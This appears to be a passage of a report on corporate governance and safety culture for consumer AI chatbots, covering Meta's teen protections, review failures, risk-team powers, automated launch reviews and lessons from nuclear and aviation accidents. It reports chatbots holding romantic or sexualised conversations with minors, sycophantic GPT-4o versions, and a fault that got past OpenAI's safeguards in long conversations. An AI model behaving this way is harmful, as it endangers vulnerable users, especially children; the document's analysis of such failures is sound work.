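Teenagers kept access to the assistant, which the Content Risk Standards had also covered. Since April 2026, parents who use supervision have been able to see which topics their teenager raised with it in the past week. Meta's *Helping Parents Understand the Conversations Their Teens Are Having With AI* (2026) gives examples ranging from school and travel to health and wellbeing. Parents can open a topic to see a narrower category, such as mental health, but not the conversation. A parent who sees "mental health" can't tell whether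 the child was writing an essay or asking for help, or how the chatbot answered. Showing parents the whole conversation would tell them, but some teenagers would then stop asking for help. In July the company announced a more targeted measure, alerting parents if a teenager's chats suggest suicide, according to ABC News' *Meta says it will alert parents if teen AI chats suggest suicide* (2026).

Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app* that Meta extended the weekly list of topics to its separate Meta AI app in October 2026. Parents can also choose a "Limited Content" setting that is stricter than the default for teenagers, but both measures still depend on a parent using them.

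A New Mexico court imposed a firmer rule in August 2026, when it ruled in the state's lawsuit. The First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) orders Meta to prevent users under 18 from having romantic or sexualised interactions with its chatbots. Meta must also stop adults in the state from using a chatbot to simulate or discuss such an interaction with a minor, which covers the product Sinha objected to in 2024. The order lasts five years, though that period can be paused during an appeal.

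The judge was not persuaded by Meta's argument that people had used the chatbots in ways it hadn't intended. He found such misuse "not only foreseeable but reasonably expected". Meta had spent much of the trial explaining how often teenagers get round its age checks, yet it expressed surprise that teenagers and others didn't use the chatbots as instructed.

Later that month Meta reached a settlement with 51 other attorneys general. Torrez said he had hoped it would include New Mexico's direct ban on romantic and sexualised chatbot interactions with minors (Gioino, 2026, *Meta's $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections*). Outside New Mexico, teenagers' protection from romantic chatbots therefore depends largely on Meta's own policies, which the company can change, and on how accurately its software estimates users' ages.

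### Why so many approvals failed

Adding approvers helps very little when they all tend to miss the same problems. Suppose each of four approvers has an even chance of catching a bad passage. If their chances are independent, all four will miss it only about 6% of the time. If there is also a 30% chance that some shared reason leads all of them to let it through, the chance of a miss rises to 34%, and doubling the number of approvers reduces it only to 30%.

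Each approver may check only their own department's question. A lawyer may ask whether the law forbids a chatbot to flirt with a minor. Evelyn Douek, who teaches law at Stanford, told Reuters that "legally we don't have the answers yet" on chatbots' output, so the lawyer could honestly report no clear prohibition. An engineer may ask whether contractors can apply the rule consistently, and they can. Someone in public policy may ask whether it fits the company's position on free expression. All three could approve the passage without anyone asking whether a chatbot should be flirting with a child, and each might assume from the other signatures that somebody had. This explanation is plausible, but it is an inference, because the reported list of approvers shows which departments signed and not what Meta asked them to check.

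Douek also distinguished between a platform that lets a user post troubling material and a company that produces the material itself. Meta had years of practice deciding which posts to remove, where a strict rule silences people in a way that a chatbot declining to flirt with a fourteen-year-old does not. Approvers who carried over habits from moderating posts would have been too permissive, and the reference to "non-censorship" in the meeting summary suggests that people at Meta were thinking about chatbots in those terms.

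The document's format may have made the passages easier to approve. An acceptable example looks mild beside a worse one, so reviewers tend to ask whether the line between them is in the right place. They are less likely to ask whether both should be prohibited. Many of the surviving examples do come in such pairs, but how the reviewers read them is a guess. The document's length also made individual passages easier to miss. If four people each read a random 20 of its 200 pages, there is about a two-in-three chance that none of them reads a given page.

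The documents offer more support for the idea that approvers knew what the chief executive wanted. The meeting summary records Zuckerberg's preference for fewer restrictions, and the employees' messages show that at least some staff treated parental controls as already decided. Someone who knew this would have had good reason not to start another argument over one passage. But the documents concern companions and parental controls, and they don't show that the people who approved the standards knew of his preference or that it changed anyone's mind. He had also reportedly favoured some limits for teenagers, so an approver who wanted to object could have cited him in support.

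Earlier drafts of the standards could help decide between these explanations. If a draft banned romantic talk with minors and someone loosened it after the February meeting, pressure from the top becomes a much more likely explanation. If the passage allowing it was there from the start and nobody commented on it, the approvers probably either missed it or thought it was someone else's concern. A long exchange of comments about the age limit would rule out a slip.

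Each cause has a different remedy. If approvers considered only their own questions, Meta could make one person responsible for everything in the standards that involves children, including how the rules work together. If they didn't read closely, Meta could plant ten plainly unacceptable examples in a draft and count how many they find. If they found only four, Meta would know that their approval meant little before any contractor used the document. Neither remedy would do much about pressure from the top, because Sinha, Davis and Clegg saw the dangers without any planted examples, and the staff who wanted parental controls could press for them but couldn't delay a launch.

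## Risk teams and their power to stop a launch

Risk specialists in banks, like Meta's safety staff, have to restrain colleagues who bring in the money. Most large banks divide risk work according to a model called the three lines of defence. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2023) adapts this model to AI companies.

### Who does what

The first line is the people who build and sell the product and also manage its risks. In a large company, responsibility starts with the manager of a single AI product and rises to an executive such as the chief technology officer. Schuett advises against splitting this responsibility between executives, because that can dilute it.

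The second line is a separate risk function, usually a risk management team and a legal and compliance team. It supplies expertise that the first line lacks, and it monitors and challenges the first line's work. In Schuett's sample organisation chart, a chief risk officer runs the risk management team and reports to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee.

The third line is internal audit, which checks the work of the other two and reports to the board's audit committee rather than management. Most directors work part-time and depend on executives for information about those same executives, so they need an ally inside the company who is independent of management.

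This model does not give the second line the right to refuse a launch. Schuett places a legal team in the second line only if it has no decision power and merely supports the first. A company could therefore adopt the whole model and still let the head of product overrule every specialist.

Suppose a company wants to launch a companion chatbot for teenagers. The three lines might divide the work like this:

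| Line | Who | What they would check | What they could refuse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | Product manager and engineers | Whether the companion flirts, encourages secrecy or misses signs of a crisis in long test conversations | To put the feature forward for launch |
| Second | Child-safety specialists, risk managers and lawyers | Whether those tests were realistic, whether the age checks work, and whether the rules on romance are lawful and sensible | To sign off, which stops the launch only if the company requires a signature |
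| Third | Internal auditors | Whether the other two lines really did their checks, and whether warnings reached the people deciding | To assure the board that the process works |

Schuett describes several ways the lines of defense can miss a risk. Nobody may be responsible for it, two teams may each assume the other is handling it, or the responsible person may lack the expertise, information or time. With the companion, engineers might add a memory late in development. The privacy lawyer checks that the company stores the memories lawfully and assumes the child-safety specialist has considered how the companion will use them, but the specialist reviewed the version without a memory. After the launch, the companion keeps reminding a fifteen-year-old of the boy who left her. An auditor who followed the feature from proposal to release would probably notice the gap, though perhaps not until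 months later.

### Doubts about the model

The model can be slow and expensive, since several teams may check the same thing. Schuett considers some overlap justified, especially where a missed risk could be catastrophic. A more serious worry is that the model may create a false sense of security. He quotes Davies and Zhivitskaya, who studied the model in finance: "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". A product manager may test less carefully because she expects the risk team to find whatever she misses, while the risk team assumes she has tested carefully.

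Critics also say that the second line is often too close to the people seeking profit and comes to share their appetite for risk. This can get worse if the risk team's budget comes out of the product group's, because the head of risk then has to ask for staff from an executive whose launch she may have delayed.

Schuett found no high-quality study of whether the model reduces risk, although 88% of 415 chief auditors surveyed in Austria, Germany and Switzerland in 2021 said that their organisation used it. A little evidence supports internal audit on its own. A survey of 37 chief auditors at multinational companies in Germany found that managers of audited units perceived a greater decline in risk than managers of other units did, but audits that gave managers false comfort would produce the same result.

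When Schuett wrote, neither the big technology companies nor the smaller AI laboratories seemed to have adopted the model. The big companies had risk management teams, but these mostly dealt with dangers to the business, such as lawsuits and bad publicity. A team like that might object to an AI companion for teenagers because parents could sue, but it would have less reason to object to a harm that nobody was likely to trace to the company.

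### What makes an objection count

If a risk team is only advisory, a child-safety specialist can record her objection to a feature, but the head of product may launch it anyway. If she has a veto, the launch waits until she is satisfied. But a veto can make a reviewer too cautious, because she may get the blame for a harmful launch and no credit for a successful one. Product teams may also learn to describe new features as minor updates to avoid her review.

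A good compromise is to let the risk team place a hold on a launch that only a named executive can lift, by giving written reasons. The executive can still accept the risk, but a manager can't set the objection aside before the executive sees it.

Companies' published policies on catastrophic risk give risk teams both weaker and stronger powers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which makes recommendations to the company's leaders, who can also make decisions without it. Anthropic's May 2025 policy made a Responsible Scaling Officer responsible for approving relevant training and deployment decisions, and the officer and the chief executive made the final determination together. Neither arrangement was designed for harms such as a companion chatbot making a teenager lonelier.

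Even a formal veto is weak if the reviewer's pay and promotion depend on the head of product, so the reviewer needs a separate reporting line. A chief risk officer who reports only to the chief executive has a milder version of the same problem, which is why the second route to the board in Schuett's chart matters.

Objections are easier to act on early in a project. If a risk specialist asks a team to leave romance out of an AI companion that is still a two-page proposal, the team only has to delete a paragraph. A week before launch, the same request could waste six months of work, and she will be under pressure to accept a warning label instead. But an early review can't cover a model that nobody has trained yet, so the company also needs a later review that can still stop the release.

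The number of reviewers matters too. Six people working 40 hours a week can spend four hours on each of 60 weekly launches. If engineers start building twice as fast and the number of launches doubles, the same six people have only two hours for each.

Reviewers also need to see how people use the product. Schuett cites research finding that a second line may not realise it sees only what the first line chooses to show it. A reviewer who sees only a slide about the companion's average user won't learn that many of the longest conversations take place after midnight with thirteen-year-olds. With direct access to usage data, ideally with names removed, she could look for this herself.

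When tests give no clear answer, someone has to bear the burden of proof. An AI companion launches if the risk specialist has to prove that it is harmful, as OpenAI's testers in effect had to with the flattering GPT-4o update, but waits if the product team has to prove that it is safe enough. Requiring proof of safety would be wasteful for a new font but reasonable for a feature that gives children a simulated girlfriend.

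### What responsible-AI staff have reported

Two interview studies from before the spread of companion chatbots suggest that many specialists had little power to stop a launch. For *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (2021), Rakova and colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners at 19 organisations about responsible-AI work, which means finding and reducing the social harms of AI products. Companies commonly acted only after outside pressure, such as bad press. Staff often did the work on top of their official jobs, and their performance metrics gave them little credit for it.

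In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali and colleagues interviewed technology workers whose job was to bring ethics into product development. These workers struggled to get attention in companies organised around launches, and to quantify their concerns when colleagues had numerical targets. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the relationships they relied on. Raising a problem therefore became a personal risk, particularly for people from marginalised groups.

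Both studies rely on staff accounts of their own work, and an ethics specialist may overestimate how often she was right. Product managers might have described some of the same objections as vague or late. But Meta provides an example of the reorganisation that staff complained about. It dissolved its Responsible AI unit in 2023 (Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji, 2025, *Does Meta Care About User Safety?*) and released its companions early the following year.

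### Looking for hazards systematically

Hazard analysis methods identify how a system could cause harm before it does. Engineers have used them on aircraft and nuclear plants for decades. In *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering*, Martelaro, Smith and Zilovic (2022) asked eight people who worked on or taught about complex systems why AI teams used these methods so little. The researchers had approached 37 people, and two of the eight who took part wanted to see the questions first so that they could get approval to speak.

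The interviewees said formal methods were mainly for regulated industries. Elsewhere, teams saw the work as slow and had little incentive to do it, and some organisations discouraged it because a record of known hazards could make them look culpable. One company liked a participant's new method but found it too complicated for the team's schedule. Others said they had to start again whenever the system changed. Teams that did track hazards tended to use spreadsheets, which somebody had to update by hand.

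Company culture could help or hinder efforts to identify hazards. One interviewee's former employer had paid a bonus to anyone who reported a potential failure that later occurred. On another team, colleagues usually left a designer out of hazard discussions "because he doesn't have AI in his title". For a companion chatbot, the designer might best understand why users find it hard to leave. Eight interviews are too few to show how common any of this was, and many companies' methods have probably changed since 2022.

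*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) tests System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) on three AI systems: a warning system for sepsis in premature babies, an automatic insulin controller, and text-to-image tools. STPA treats safety as a property of the whole system, including the people and organisations that run it. The analyst lists the losses to avoid and the hazards that could cause them, then draws a diagram of who controls what and what feedback they receive. The analyst then identifies actions that would be unsafe in particular circumstances and works out how each could happen.

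In the example of the teenage companion, the loss might be a child's health, and the hazard might be that the companion encourages her to hide a crisis from her parents. One unsafe action would be for the product manager to release the memory feature before anyone had tested it in conversations lasting several weeks. The analyst then asks how that could happen. Perhaps the manager's dashboard shows return visits but not distress, or the safety reviewer never learns about late changes. An ordinary test of the model would not find these problems because they lie outside the model.

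The main steps worked for all three systems, though Rismani and colleagues had to adapt them to opaque models and complex outputs. They found that STPA could reveal hazards that build up from separate small problems, and could trace a harm to someone able to prevent it. The researchers did the analysis themselves, with access to people who knew the systems, and didn't measure whether the analysis prevented injuries. For the insulin controller, the lead researcher met specialists monthly for eight months. A company that updates its chatbot every few months would need a much faster version or have to save the full method for its riskiest features.

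### Meta automates its reviews

For years, Meta could not send a product update to billions of users until risk assessors had approved it, which gave its second line something close to a veto. The assessors looked at privacy, harm to minors and the spread of misleading or toxic content. *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (Allyn and Bond, 2025) reported from internal documents that the company planned to automate up to 90% of these assessments.

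Under Meta's new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire and in most cases gets an "instant decision" from an AI system. The decision lists risks and requirements, and the team itself confirms before launch that it has met the requirements. Human review is no longer the default, but the team can ask for it, for example when a project involves new risks. In terms of the three lines, this change moved much of the power to approve a launch from the second line to the first.

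Michel Protti, Meta's chief privacy officer for product, said the aim was to "simplify decision-making". Meta told Allyn and Bond that it was automating only low-risk decisions, that people would still handle "novel and complex issues", and that it audited the automated decisions. But the documents showed that Meta was considering automation in AI safety, youth risk and violent or false content. The two accounts are compatible if Meta regards some changes in those areas as low-risk. Moving a button in a teenager's settings is probably low-risk, but giving her AI companion a memory is not, so the safeguard depends on who classifies each change.

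Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, saw room to streamline the reviews but thought too much automation would make them worse. He pointed out that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that Meta doesn't primarily evaluate them on privacy. It does evaluate product teams on how quickly they launch. He said some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks". A former executive, speaking anonymously, expected less scrutiny and more harm. Katie Harbath, who spent a decade in public policy at Facebook, was more favourable, saying that automation could reduce duplicated effort and that a company wanting both speed and quality would need more AI, with people as a check.

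A capable model can suggest dangers that a tired reviewer would miss, and it can include a question about children in every review. Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji, of the privacy group EPIC, therefore overstate their case when they argue that AI can only copy patterns from past reviews and so can't identify new risks. They are more convincing when they warn that a system trained on Meta's past approvals could learn Meta's past tolerance for risk. Another problem is that the system works from a questionnaire, so it can't assess a feature that the product team forgot to mention.

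Automation could improve the reviews if it gave people more time for the difficult cases. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company reviews 1,000 changes a year and 20 have a serious flaw. Hurried reviewers catch 12 of them. The company then uses software to handle 900 of the changes, and the software catches one serious flaw in five. The reviewers have ten times as long for each of the other 100 and catch nine in ten. If 15 of the flawed changes reach a person, the company catches 14 or 15 of the 20. If only eight do, it catches about ten, fewer than before. The new system catches more flaws than the old one only if at least 12 of the 20 reach a person, and at Meta the product teams usually choose which changes do.

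A random audit would be a weak safeguard. If five of the 900 changes were flawed and auditors examined 45, they would have less than a one-in-four chance of examining any of the flawed ones. Checking every change that affects children would be better.

The invented company also kept all its reviewers, whereas Meta was replacing reviewers by the autumn. After the NPR report that spring, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, complained of "unfortunate mischaracterizations". Meta said the changes were unrelated to replacing human reviewers, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. That October, Meta cut more than 100 jobs in its risk organisation. Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams* quotes the company telling employees that, because of better automation and technical controls, "we don't need as many roles". Most of those leaving had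 reviewed projects for privacy and integrity risks, according to insiders cited in The Week's *Meta layoffs* (2025).

Protti's memo said the automated process had produced "more accurate and reliable compliance outcomes". In March 2026, Protti wrote in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* that AI was now at the core of the programme, where it fills in documents, finds relevant legal requirements and flags possible problems during development. He added that it "doesn't replace human judgment — it strengthens it", as quoted in PYMNTS's *Meta Deploys AI to Accelerate and Enhance Risk Review During Product Development*. Meta could test his claim about accuracy by giving the same old proposals, including some that later caused harm, to the software and to experienced reviewers who didn't know the outcomes.

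Meta says its newer AI systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people when acting against violating content in content moderation, which is separate from launch review (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). Employees described the switch to these systems as a mess that had left "skeleton teams". Even if Meta's figure is right, it is weak evidence about launch reviews. A moderation system handles enormous numbers of similar posts, and users appeal when it gets one wrong. A launch reviewer may see only one AI companion for teenagers in a year and not learn for another year whether approving it was a mistake.

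Human review did not guarantee safety either. Meta released its romantic companions despite warnings from safety staff, when people still did almost all of its reviews.

### What companies put in writing

Stelling and colleagues, who work at the organisation SaferAI, rated the safety frameworks of 12 AI companies in December 2025. A framework is a company's published policy for managing catastrophic risks, such as AI-assisted biological weapons or cyberattacks. The researchers scored each one from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria, many of them adapted from aviation, nuclear power and finance. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 34%. These are some of the governance scores for companies with well-known chatbots:

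| Company | Governance overall | Executive risk officer | Ability to challenge management | Internal audit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 49% | 75% | 25% | 25% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 25% | 10% or less | 50% |
| xAI | 16% | 0% | 10% or less | 10% |
| Meta | 15% | 0% | 25% | 0% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 0% | 10% or less | 10% |

Eight of the 12 companies scored 10% or lower on risk culture. The chipmaker Nvidia scored highest, at 75%, for promising regular safety drills and interviews with engineers about early signs of risk. xAI scored 50% for commitments that included possibly surveying employees about future developments in AI.

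These scores rate documents, which can be better or worse than what the companies actually do. Meta scored zero for internal audit because its framework gives auditors no role, although Schuett noted that the big technology companies all seem to have them. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they scored whether a commitment was present, not how well it would work. They also disclose that SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. Anthropic has since replaced the policy they scored.

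Because the frameworks deal mainly with catastrophes, the ratings are weak evidence about a company's conduct or everyday harm to consumers. A company could score 100% without checking whether its companion flirts with children, or score poorly despite having an excellent child-safety team. The ratings do show that companies could strengthen their governance commitments by copying one another. A framework that combined the best governance commitments from all 12 companies would score 75% in that category, while the median company scored 20%.

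## What research on safety culture says and how well it applies

A company that adopted its rivals' best governance commitments but carried them out mechanically would lack what the nuclear industry calls a "safety culture." The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), which advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), introduced the term in its 1986 report on the Chernobyl disaster.

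### From Chernobyl to a general idea

The term had been spreading for five years when INSAG first defined it, in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991). Under that definition, an organisation has a safety culture if its characteristics and its people's attitudes ensure that safety issues get, "as an overriding priority", the attention their significance warrants. A plant can therefore have no safety culture. Many researchers now use the term more neutrally, so that every organisation has a safety culture, whether strong or weak.

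INSAG divided safety culture into a framework, for which managers are responsible, and the way staff respond to it. It said managers should not, for example, reward output alone or punish mistakes so harshly that staff hide them. INSAG expected everyone in the industry to reply, "But this is what we do already", so it added more than 100 questions to help organisations examine themselves. One is whether anybody can identify a case in which a person's attitude to safety helped to decide a promotion.

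INSAG, which advises the IAEA, also revised its view of Chernobyl. In 1986 it had relied on Soviet experts, who blamed the accident almost entirely on the plant's operators. By 1992 it had learned that some of the operators' supposed violations had broken no rule. It also put more weight on the reactor's design, in which inserting the control rods could at first speed up the reaction instead of slowing it. Engineers had discovered this at another plant in 1983, but nobody had corrected it. INSAG still thought the operators had acted with very poor judgement, but it now found a deficient safety culture among designers, builders and regulators too.

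The idea has since spread beyond nuclear power. ICRPaedia's *Safety culture* (2019) gives a later IAEA definition that covers protection and safety in general. Rolina (2018) argues in *From nuclear safety to railway safety culture* that the nuclear industry's high-level principles could help railways. These principles are general enough to transfer easily, but they don't explain how sensible people come to accept a danger.

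### Getting used to danger

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of its booster rockets. Hot gas was never supposed to damage them, but after a flight in 1981 engineers found that it had eroded one. They investigated and concluded that the ring had rubber to spare, and flights continued. When later flights came back with more damage, they compared it with the damage they had already accepted. The night before Challenger's last launch, engineers at the boosters' manufacturer argued against flying in the cold, which stiffens rubber. NASA officials challenged their evidence, and the manufacturer's managers overruled them.

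In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Vaughan described the normalisation of deviance, in which repeated departures from a safety standard come to seem acceptable because nothing has yet gone wrong. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the official inquiry, considered the erosion of the shuttle's O-ring seals a warning. Although it had not yet caused a catastrophe, he wrote, there was "no guarantee that it will not the next time" (quoted in Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, *Affirmative safety*, 2024). Challenger's last flight was the shuttle programme's 25th. If every flight had carried a 1-in-25 chance of disaster, there would still have been a 38% chance that the first 24 all succeeded.

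OpenAI may have moved toward tolerating departures from its own standards in April 2025, when it withdrew one sycophantic version of GPT-4o and restored an earlier one that it knew was also sycophantic, in violation of its Model Spec. Meta's failure was different because its rules themselves allowed chatbots to have romantic conversations with children.

A company can also respond to a known danger by relaxing its standard. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) examines what AI developers could learn from past disasters, including the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank. The bank's risk department ran a test that showed its bonds were vulnerable to a rise in interest rates. The bank responded by changing core assumptions in its risk model. About two and a half years later, after rates had risen, it sold bonds at a loss and collapsed in a run on its deposits.

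Organisations can become more dangerous even when there are no warning signs to explain away. In *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997), the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen pictured people working in a space with three boundaries. Beyond the first, the organisation goes bankrupt; beyond the second, people have more work than they can bear; and beyond the third, accidents happen. Managers push for lower costs and staff look for easier ways to work, and both pressures move the organisation towards the third boundary. People feel the first two every day, but they may not know where the third is until they have crossed it.

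One of Rasmussen's examples was the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a British ferry that capsized outside the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987 after sailing with its bow doors open. The disaster killed 193 people. The crewman who should have closed the doors was asleep, and the officer responsible for checking was also supposed to be on the bridge by departure time. The captain couldn't see the doors and assumed they were shut unless someone told him otherwise. The company wanted prompt departures and had turned down captains' requests for a warning light. People responsible for the ship, the harbour and the timetable had all made choices that seemed reasonable to them, and few of them could see how those choices would combine.

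The same could happen with a chatbot. Suppose one team extends its memory so that it feels more familiar. Another shortens the test conversations from 200 messages to 50 to save computing power. A third lowers the sensitivity of the software that detects users in crisis, because human reviewers can't keep up with the alerts. Each change may be harmless if the other two teams change nothing.

### When defences fail together

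The psychologist James Reason said that Chernobyl had stimulated his interest in the organisational causes of accidents, according to Aerossurance's *Chernobyl*. He compared an organisation's defences to slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, but an accident happens only when holes in all the slices line up. Some holes are mistakes people make at the time, such as the Chernobyl crew's decision to change a test procedure on the spot. Others exist for years before an accident, such as the faulty control rods and the weak regulator.

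Kroll and colleagues regard the Swiss cheese model as outdated because it assumes that failures are random. That criticism applies more to a simple reading of the model than to Reason's own work, in which he stresses that management decisions can open several holes at once. Defences that share a weakness add less protection than independent ones, as the approvals of Meta's chatbot rules suggest, and the weakness can be hard to spot. Suppose a company has four defences, each of which misses a given danger one time in ten. If they fail independently, all four miss it once in 10,000 launches. Now suppose that one launch in twenty is rushed, and that each defence misses the danger half the time in those launches. Each defence's average failure rate rises only from 10% to 12%, but all four now miss the danger about once in 310 launches. Nearly all of those failures happen in the rushed launches,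 so an audit of typical launches would find little wrong.

OpenAI's model safeguards, self-harm tests and monitoring seem to have shared a weakness of this kind in early 2025, when a fault that appeared only after hundreds of messages could get past all three.

The sociologist Charles Perrow doubted that extra defences could make every system safe. His main case was the nuclear plant at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which had a partial meltdown in 1979. A relief valve stuck open, but a light in the control room showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators thought the valve was shut, misread what was happening in the reactor and cut back its emergency cooling.

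In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Perrow argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in unexpected ways and are tightly coupled, meaning that one failure leads to the next before anyone can intervene. Adding a safety device may increase the risk, because it is another part that can interact with the rest.

Other researchers, including Karlene Roberts, studied organisations that did similarly dangerous work with few accidents, such as aircraft carriers. The researchers called these high-reliability organisations and credited their record to habits such as treating small irregularities as warnings, checking one another's work and letting junior staff stop an operation. On one American carrier, a sailor reported that he had lost a tool on the flight deck, where an engine could have sucked it in. Officers sent aircraft that were already flying to bases on land until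 the crew found the tool, and the next day they held a ceremony to commend the sailor.

Neither side can easily prove its case. An organisation with a good record may have been lucky, as NASA was for its first 24 shuttle flights. Perrow's theory is hard to refute because an accident that hasn't happened yet may still be inevitable. Kroll and colleagues follow the engineer Nancy Leveson, who holds that added controls can help if engineers derive them from an explicit model of the whole system and keep checking them against it. Removing the hazard is better still, because that reduces complexity as well as risk. For example, a company that doesn't want its characters to flirt with teenagers could keep teenagers away from romantic characters instead of adding a filter to each one.

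Chatbots have the unexpected interactions that worried Perrow, but how tightly coupled they are differs between the company and the user. The coupling was fairly loose for OpenAI, whose staff could replace a bad model in about a day, but it is very tight for a user in crisis, because nobody checks a dangerous answer before the user reads it.

### Measuring culture and climate

Researchers often study safety climate, which is easier to measure than culture. It is what employees say, in surveys, about the priority their organisation gives to safety. Griffin and Curcuruto trace the idea to the psychologist Dov Zohar, who in 1980 defined it in terms of workers' shared perceptions. Employees typically rate a list of statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). These examples are invented, but the factory versions are in the style of real surveys:

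| Subject | Statement for a factory | Statement for a chatbot company |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Management commitment | Managers act quickly when someone reports a hazard. | Executives act quickly when a test finds a risk to users. |
| Work pressure | We skip safety steps to meet production targets. | We shorten safety tests to meet launch dates. |
| Safety systems | Inspections here find real problems. | Launch reviews here find real problems. |
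| Reporting | I can report my own mistakes without getting into trouble. | I can report a flaw in my own feature without harming my career. |
| Knowledge | I know which of my mistakes could injure someone. | I know which of my decisions could harm a user. |

Researchers reverse the scores for statements such as those on work pressure, then average each person's answers. They also check whether team members agree, because two teams can both average 3.5 when only one has a shared climate. Everyone on that team might score 3 or 4, while the other team is split between 2s and 5s, perhaps because its managers gave the 5s.

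To study culture itself, researchers also interview people, sit in on meetings and read documents. nuclearsafety.info's *Nuclear Safety Culture* quotes the organisational psychologist Edgar Schein's advice to look for conflicts between an organisation's stated values and its behaviour, then find out what drives the behaviour. These methods take much longer than a survey, and two observers may disagree about what they saw.

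### Does a better climate prevent accidents?

In *Workplace Safety*, a meta-analysis that combined the results of many studies, Christian, Bradley-Geist and colleagues (2009) compared the personal and organisational factors that might affect accidents and injuries. They found that a group's safety climate had the strongest association with these outcomes. However, most of the studies measured climate and accidents at the same time, and many relied on the same workers to report both. Workers who have recently been injured may well rate their managers lower, which could account for some of the association.

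Beus, Payne and colleagues (2010) addressed this problem in *Safety Climate and Injuries* by separating studies that measured climate first from those that counted injuries first. In the table, a correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and −1 means a perfect linear relationship in which injuries fall as the climate improves.

| What researchers measured first | What they compared it with | Correlation | Results combined |
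| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Group's safety climate | Later injuries | −0.24 | 11 |
| Perceived management commitment to safety | Later injuries | −0.30 | 10 |
| Injuries | Group's later safety climate | −0.29 | 10 |
| Injuries | Individuals' later views of safety | −0.16 | 32 |

Injuries predicted a group's later safety climate slightly better than climate predicted later injuries. An earlier meta-analysis by the psychologist Sharon Clarke found the reverse, with correlations of −0.33 when researchers measured climate first and −0.22 when they counted injuries first. However, her analysis mixed individuals' views with those of groups. Climate and injuries probably affect each other.

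The correlation of −0.24 between safety climate and injuries is useful but modest. If both follow bell curves, about 58% of groups with a worse-than-typical climate will have more injuries than the typical group, compared with 42% of groups with a better climate. The relationship also varied so much between settings that in some there may be none. Perceived management commitment was a more dependable predictor, which suggests that workers learn more from what their managers do than from safety posters.

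He et al. (2019), in *How is safety climate formed?*, call safety climate a "robust predictor" of safety outcomes. That is fair if it means that better climates tend to go with fewer injuries, but that correlation doesn't show how many injuries a company would prevent by improving its climate. Newer machinery, for example, could both improve the climate and reduce injuries. Some surveys also ask how dangerous the job is, which inflates the correlation because roofers can have excellent managers and still fall more often than office workers.

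The injury counts are unreliable too. Beus and colleagues cite an official American audit suggesting that up to two-thirds of workplace injuries go unreported. If workers in a good climate are more willing to report injuries, the studies will understate the benefit.

### How well the research fits consumer AI

Almost all of these studies concern injuries to workers. In a factory, the people who answer the survey are also the people who get hurt, so if they think too well of their managers, an accident quickly changes their minds. A chatbot company's staff may never hear about a user who stops taking her medication, so their answers could stay favourable even when users are harmed. Hospitals are a closer comparison, since patients bear most of the harm from poor treatment, but a nurse usually sees the patient again the next morning and can notice the harm. A chatbot company could make harm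 to users more visible to its staff by having product managers regularly read real conversations that went badly, with names removed.

The harm is also diffuse and may take months to appear. Investigators of an aircraft crash have wreckage in one place and can usually work out what failed, whereas a suicide can have many causes, as OpenAI argued in the Raine case. Beus and colleagues found that safety climate surveys predicted injuries less well the longer researchers kept counting injuries after the survey. A company's climate could change several times before anyone knew how many users a launch had harmed.

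Chatbot companies also release products far more often than nuclear companies build reactors. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in a year. Frequent releases give a company more chances to learn, and a bad model is easier to withdraw than a reactor with faulty control rods. But each release without a visible disaster also gives the company another reason to relax. Executives may take more risks because they can reverse a launch, even though they can't undo any harm to users in the meantime.

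The software industry has a method for slowing down releases that go wrong. Kroll and colleagues describe site reliability engineering, the discipline of keeping large online services running. Engineers and executives agree in advance on an error budget, the amount of failure they will tolerate. A service with a 99.9% availability target can be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Once those minutes are used up, the company holds back new features until the service is stable again. Executives can usually override the rule, but at companies that take it seriously, an override is embarrassing and leads to a formal review.

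A similar error budget could cover harmful answers in test conversations, giving a safety specialist a rule to invoke when a popular feature exceeds the limit. But it would be harder to enforce than a budget for outages. An outage shows up within seconds and annoys paying customers, so executives have their own reasons to respect the limit. An increase in emotional dependence may go unnoticed for months and even look like good retention. An error budget also treats some failures as acceptable, which is much harder to justify when the failure is an answer that encourages suicide than when it is a slow website.

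Rasmussen's model fits consumer AI particularly well because usage figures arrive much faster than evidence of injury, so a team can see the commercial boundary much more clearly than the safety boundary. By the time a family complains about one version of a chatbot, the team may have released four newer ones.

Finally, the industry has no agreed accident rate. Aviation authorities count accidents per million flights, using a common definition. Chatbot companies haven't settled what counts as an accident or whether to count it per user, per conversation or per hour. OpenAI's estimate for psychosis or mania can't serve as an accident rate, because a company's figure could be high if many of its users were already unwell before they used the chatbot.

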